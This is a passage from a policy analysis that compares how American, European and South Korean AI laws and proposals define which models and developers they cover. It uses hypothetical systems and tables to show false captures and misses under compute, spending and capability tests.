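They also concede that their approach could cover too few general models. If dangerous abilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate those models. They suggest a second set of rules for smaller firms, which might work if only a manageable number had the dangerous ability. That seems unlikely in biology, where so many developers are university groups. They also suggest investing heavily in defences, which wouldn't require anyone to define a model.

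The result is different if a large company owns the same tool. Once a company is covered, its duties can extend to everything it builds. The paper's example of a disclosure rule covers dangerous tendencies in "any of the models or systems" a developer is training, storing or deploying. Under such a rule, a large AI company would have to report that its small protein-design tool had learned to make toxins. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would require this, because their risk frameworks apply only to frontier models. If the team left to found a start-up with an identical tool, the start-up would have no duty to report it, even though the tool would be just as dangerous.

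#### A large company with harmless products

Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year on general models that answer customers' questions about phone bills. The sample definition covers the company even though its models are two years behind the leading ones and nobody considers them dangerous.

How much this mistake matters depends on the duties the law imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave these open and describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations face. A yearly statement that it had found no dangerous abilities would cost the company very little. Licensing and inspection would be expensive, and the regulator would waste its scarce experts' time on AI that handles phone bills.

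A spending threshold gives companies a good deal of certainty, because a firm usually knows its budget in advance and a high threshold clearly excludes small start-ups. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below it, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one.

A comparison of five hypothetical developers shows how much the choice of financial test matters.

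| Developer | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer with $600 million yearly revenue and one mediocre model above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost $80 million | Heavier tier | Heavier tier | Lowest tier | Outside |
| Start-up with no revenue, $1.2 billion spent last year and a leading general model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Lighter tier | Outside | Lowest tier | Covered |
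| Laboratory with $100 million yearly revenue, $500 million yearly AI spending and a general model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Lighter tier | Lighter tier | Middle tier | Outside |
| Efficient laboratory with $200 million yearly AI spending and a leading general model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| University group with a $10,000 protein-design tool | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

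The sample text handles the start-up best and the laboratory in the third row worst. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a laboratory that spent $900 million a year, a third of it on one training run, could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still fall below the billion-dollar threshold. A lower threshold would fix this but would also cover more phone-bill companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step. In this design, a single large model would bring a company under the law, and the duties would then apply to the company's conduct as a whole. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this design, since its licensed assessors look at a very large developer's governance and internal use of frontier models.

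### Anthropic's version

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, notes that American bills tend to combine a high compute threshold with a cost or revenue figure. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June takes a different approach. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either $500 million in revenue from AI or $1 billion in research and development spending. By October 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which may not use the same figures.

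The threshold is so low that almost any company spending $1 billion on developing general models will have crossed it, so the company test mostly determines who is covered. The retailer would no longer be covered because its revenue doesn't come from AI, while the start-up with no revenue would now be covered because of its spending. Models between Europe's threshold and California's, such as Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would also be covered. The efficient laboratory in the table would still be excluded because it is too small on both measures.

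Anthropic would also leave more to the states. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" federal pre-emption, limited to the specific safety functions that a federal law takes over. A state might then be able to write its own rule for small biological tools, and its power to do so would be less doubtful than under the FRONTIER Act.

### A capability definition that an agency keeps current

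A capability trigger could cover developers like the efficient laboratory. Congress could require developers to report any model with certain dangerous abilities, whatever its size, and let a federal body update the list of abilities and the tests for them. In principle this would reduce both errors, because the law would no longer cover the phone-bill company but would cover a small hacking model. It might also cover the university's protein designer, if the list included biology and didn't require models to be general-purpose.

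OpenAI has proposed giving a federal body much of the technical work such a definition would need. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's framework would write the state laws into federal law and then override the states. It would also strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, and have it measure "recursive self-improvement", the ability of AI systems to develop better ones. The institute objects that the measurement methods and threshold definitions the plan relies on don't exist yet. Until they do, a developer couldn't tell whether it was covered. Anthropic takes a similar view of timing in its framework, which starts with compute and money but leaves open that a capability threshold may make sense later.

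Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. The public depends heavily on laboratories to investigate their own models, so such a law could leave everyone knowing less. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but only with caution. An agency could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by running the tests itself, though it would first have to know that the model existed.

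An open process for updating the list would also take time. If an agency decided that a new kind of network attack should count, spent nine months designing a test and consulting the public, and then gave developers the 180 days' notice that the FRONTIER Act requires for its thresholds, the change would take effect 15 months after the decision. Abilities have often spread in about a year from the largest models to ones that run on a good home computer, so the definition might start to apply just as the ability became impossible to contain.

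The NSA can presumably move faster with its secret test. A law could gain some of that speed by letting an agency name an individual model immediately, as the European Commission can, and write the general rule later. The developer would have less warning and would need a quick way to appeal.

### South Korea's two tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves more of its definition to the government than the American laws do. It requires developers to manage risks and monitor incidents if a system's training compute passes a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's. The Act itself doesn't require such a system to be general-purpose, so a very large weather model could be covered unless the decree excludes it.

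A separate category covers AI systems of any size that have "high-impact" uses. These include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and lending, some public services, school assessment, and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. A lender's credit-scoring formula could be covered if it counts as AI. A developer that isn't sure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm.

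The two tests work as alternatives, so the Act leaves out fewer small systems than a compute threshold alone would. A protein-design tool below 10²⁶ FLOP would probably still fall outside the Act if its developer built it for basic research. But the government can raise or lower the compute figure by decree, and can add fields to the list in the same way. It could make biological design a high-impact use without new legislation, which no official could do under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The drawback for developers is that their duties can change without a vote in parliament.

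## The same eight systems under each definition

Applying six of the definitions to the same eight systems shows where the definitions disagree. Five of the systems have real counterparts: a genome model about the size of Evo 2, the drug-discovery software that suggested nerve agents in 2022, a reasoning model like the 32-billion-parameter one that DeepSeek distilled from R1, an app like DeepNude, and a leading chatbot trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The transcription model is an example from the European Commission, and the credit score is the lender's three-number formula, fitted to past loans. The eighth system, a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that is several years out of date, doesn't exist yet, because the first model trained with that much compute appeared in early 2025.

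The results depend on a few assumptions. A company built the genome model, which matters because the 2023 order's reporting duty applied only to companies. The distilled model is free to download and writes attack software about as well as the leading chatbot. Nobody markets the three general models for a use on the EU's high-risk list. Defenders have learned to handle everything the old model can do.

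Each cell shows whether the system meets the definition, even if no duty applies today. The biology threshold is no longer in force, and the high-risk duties haven't taken effect yet.

| System | EU general-purpose test | EU systemic-risk class | SB 53 | Revoked biology threshold | 2026 order | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
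| Genome model, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small toxic-compound generator | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distilled reasoning model, 30 billion parameters | Covered | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered |
| Fake-nude image app | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
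| Simple credit score | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Uncertain |
| Leading chatbot above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered |
| Outdated general model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered |

The Commission has published its view of the transcription model, but no regulator or court seems to have published a decision applying these definitions to a real system of any of these kinds. Six of the eight "covered" cells belong to the two largest models.

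### The words that decide the surprising cells

A leading chatbot can probably explain more about handling pathogens than any other system in the table, but the biology threshold would have left it out because its training data isn't "primarily" biological. The same order's general threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered it. The genome model's training data is primarily biological, but the model is outside both European classes because its output isn't "language".

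#### The distilled model in Europe

The distilled model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of Europe's systemic-risk threshold, so it is not presumed to belong in the class. It might still belong, because under the European Commission's guidelines a model enters the class as soon as it meets "either of the two conditions", and one of these is matching the capabilities of the most advanced models, whatever the compute. But the guidelines leave the methods for measuring capability to later legislation, and the developer has no duty to notify below the threshold. In practice, the model would probably stay outside the class unless the Commission designated it.

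Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. For this model, that would be equivalent to between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above Europe's systemic-risk threshold but below California's.

#### The outdated model

Europe's standard for the "most advanced" models moves with the field, but an old model apparently stays in the class after newer ones overtake it. A developer presents its arguments against classification "with its notification", when the model is new, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. The guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated individually. A developer that trained a mediocre model above the threshold in 2029 could contest the classification at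 once, but one that notified the Commission of a leading model in 2025 has no obvious way to remove it from the class four years later.

SB 53 avoids this complication because it covers a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, which remains true however old the model gets.

#### The 2026 order

No system is marked "covered" in the column for the 2026 White House order. Coverage depends on a classified test of hacking ability, which five of the systems would surely fail. The distilled model might pass, and the order makes no exception for small or open models.

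However, people who had seen the framework for carrying out the order described a narrower definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what the last two terms mean. It excludes open models, although officials told companies they were considering adding them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

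If these accounts are right, the framework excludes the distilled model because anyone can download it, and the old model because it is no longer state of the art. It would cover only the leading chatbot. A capability test would then lose much of its advantage over a compute threshold, because neither would cover a small open model that was very good at hacking.

The accounts are too uncertain to settle any of the three cells. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies at the August briefing couldn't photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. One source summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the definition covers as unresolved.

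#### The credit score and the app

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* names credit scores, but it covers only "AI systems", and the lender's formula may be too simple to be one. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a summary of the draft guidelines, adds that a credit-scoring AI system is high-risk whatever else it does, so a lender couldn't avoid that classification by adding a budgeting tool.

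The European Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons, whose credit scores are on the list. But it doesn't count scoring the owner of an unincorporated business as evaluating a natural person if the system uses only business data. A self-employed plumber's score could therefore be on or off the list, depending on whether the lender looks only at the business accounts.

The fake-nude app falls outside all six definitions, but the EU bans such apps in a different part of the AI Act. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, places the ban in Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that a violation can bring the Act's highest level of penalties. Someone who checked only the high-risk list would wrongly conclude that the EU does not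 ban these apps.

### A miss or a harm outside the law's purpose

The transcription model, the toxic-compound generator and the fake-nude app have identical rows, but only the generator's row shows a mistake. Any law meant to prevent mass casualties should cover the generator, if the software is as dangerous as its predictions suggested. Leaving out the transcription model is correct because it threatens nobody. The app does serious harm, but not the kind such a law is meant to prevent, so leaving it out isn't a mistake either.

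Leaving out a system therefore counts as a miss only if the system can do the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, which has to be checked for each law. For example, leaving out the genome model is a miss under SB 53, which mentions biological weapons, but not under the 2026 order, which concerns only attacks on computer systems.

| System | Harm at issue | Definitions meant to address that harm |
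|---|---|---|
| Transcription model | Errors in a transcript | None |
| Genome model | Design of a more dangerous pathogen | Systemic-risk class, SB 53, biology threshold |
| Toxic-compound generator | Chemical weapons | Systemic-risk class, SB 53 |
| Distilled reasoning model | Large-scale attacks on computer systems | Systemic-risk class, SB 53, 2026 order |
| Fake-nude app | Sexual humiliation and extortion of individuals | None of the six; banned separately in the EU |
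| Credit score | Unfair refusal of loans | High-risk list |
| Leading chatbot | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Systemic-risk class, SB 53, 2026 order |
| Outdated general model | Little, if defences have caught up | None, on that assumption |

The EU's general-purpose test is missing from the last column because its own duties are mainly paperwork.

In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly concerned about the harm in the fourth row from cheaper, more efficient models, not only from the leading ones.

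The purpose of a law can be hard to determine when it defines the harm by reference to the models it covers. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" must come from a frontier model. Europe's "systemic risk" includes harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but only if the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Read literally, these definitions mean that no small tool can pose either kind of risk, so neither law could be faulted for missing one. A fairer comparison uses the harm itself, such as mass deaths or a large cyberattack, which is just as serious when a small system helps cause it.

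By that measure, SB 53 makes four errors on the eight systems. It misses the genome model, the toxic-compound generator and the distilled model, and it covers the outdated model unnecessarily. Leaving out the app and the credit score isn't an error. Heim and Koessler agree that other rules should handle such cases. They would address bias and discrimination through rules on how people use AI, and copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models. They think most rules on AI, including liability and criminal law, shouldn't depend on compute.

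Conversely, if a law on mass casualties covered the credit-scoring system, that would be a false capture, even though a credit score can do real harm.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

A law that joins two tests with "and" covers only the systems that meet both, while "or" covers every system that meets at least one. The difference is easiest to see with one pair of tests and one purpose, preventing mass casualties and large cyberattacks. Under the assumptions above, four of the eight systems pose those dangers: the genome model, the toxic-compound generator, the distilled model and the leading chatbot.

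A model meets the first test if it took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It meets the second if it is as good at hacking as today's leading models. For simplicity, we assume the second test is public and always gives the right answer.

| Rule | Systems covered | False captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Leading chatbot, outdated model | 1 | 3 |
| Hacking ability alone | Leading chatbot, distilled model | 0 | 2 |
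| Compute *and* hacking ability | Leading chatbot | 0 | 3 |
| Compute *or* hacking ability | Leading chatbot, outdated model, distilled model | 1 | 2 |

With "and", the law excludes the outdated model because that model fails the hacking test. This removes the only false capture, but the law also excludes the distilled model, which used too little compute. Switching from "and" to "or" brings both models under the law, which removes one miss and adds one false capture.

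This happens with any pair of tests. If a definition requires a system to meet both tests, a harmless system is a false capture only if both cover it, while a dangerous system is a miss if either leaves it out. The definition therefore can't produce more false captures or fewer misses than either test alone. If meeting one test is enough, the definition covers every system that either test covers, so it can't produce fewer false captures or more misses than either test alone.

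The totals also follow a rule. If *E* is the number of errors of both kinds, then

*E*(*A* and *B*) + *E*(*A* or *B*) = *E*(*A*) + *E*(*B*)

because every error that one test makes alone appears under exactly one of the two combinations, and every error that both tests make appears under both. In the example, 3 + 3 = 4 + 2. A combination can have fewer errors than either of its parts, but then the opposite combination must have more errors than either.

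#### What "complementing" compute means

Proposals to "complement" a compute threshold with other tests can mean joining them with "and" or with "or". Heim and Koessler's initial filter works as an "and" for the precautions that follow it, since a model must exceed the compute threshold before anyone tests it. It produces three misses among the eight systems. But they also suggest combining compute with capability tests "to ensure catching the most capable models", which sounds more like an "or". They acknowledge that some models with low compute could be dangerous and expect other laws to address part of that risk, but none of the other five definitions covers the toxic-compound generator.

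In the example, the hacking test alone does better than compute alone, and no other rule does better than the hacking test on either type of error. That result depends on the test being perfect and on someone applying it to every model, including those whose developers never come forward. A real test would reach fewer models, and compute is useful partly because regulators can use it to decide where to look.

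#### How the counts depend on judgement

The two combinations make three errors each, but the errors may not matter equally. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false capture, "and" has a weighted error of 3*k* and "or" has one of 2*k* + 1, so "or" is better whenever *k* is greater than 1. For a law that mainly requires developers to publish a few facts, *k* is surely much greater than 1. That is less obvious for a law that could delay a release for months.

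The counts also depend on a judgement about how well society has adapted to the outdated model. If defences haven't caught up with it, it is still dangerous, and covering it is correct. The "and" definition then has four misses and the "or" definition has two, with no false captures under either, so "or" is better however misses and false captures are weighted.

The results also depend on which systems are included. A law that covered everything under either SB 53 or the old biology threshold would add the genome model to California's list, reducing misses from three to two. It would add no false captures, but only because the eight systems don't include a harmless biology model above 10²³ FLOP. If the largest version of ESM3 were a ninth system and posed little risk, the same law would have two false captures instead of one. Even a law that covered everything under any of the six definitions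 would miss the toxic-compound generator, because none of them covers it.

The eight systems were chosen to illustrate problems, so they can show how the two errors trade off but not how often either occurs. Half the systems in the table are dangerous, but harmless models are far more common in reality, so a broad "or" could capture many more harmless models for each dangerous one than the example suggests. As of 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP. Nobody has published the true ratio of harmless to dangerous models, but if adding "or above 10²³ FLOP" to a law captured another 200 harmless models and one dangerous one, missing a dangerous model would have to do more than 200 times as much harm as capturing a harmless one to justify the change.
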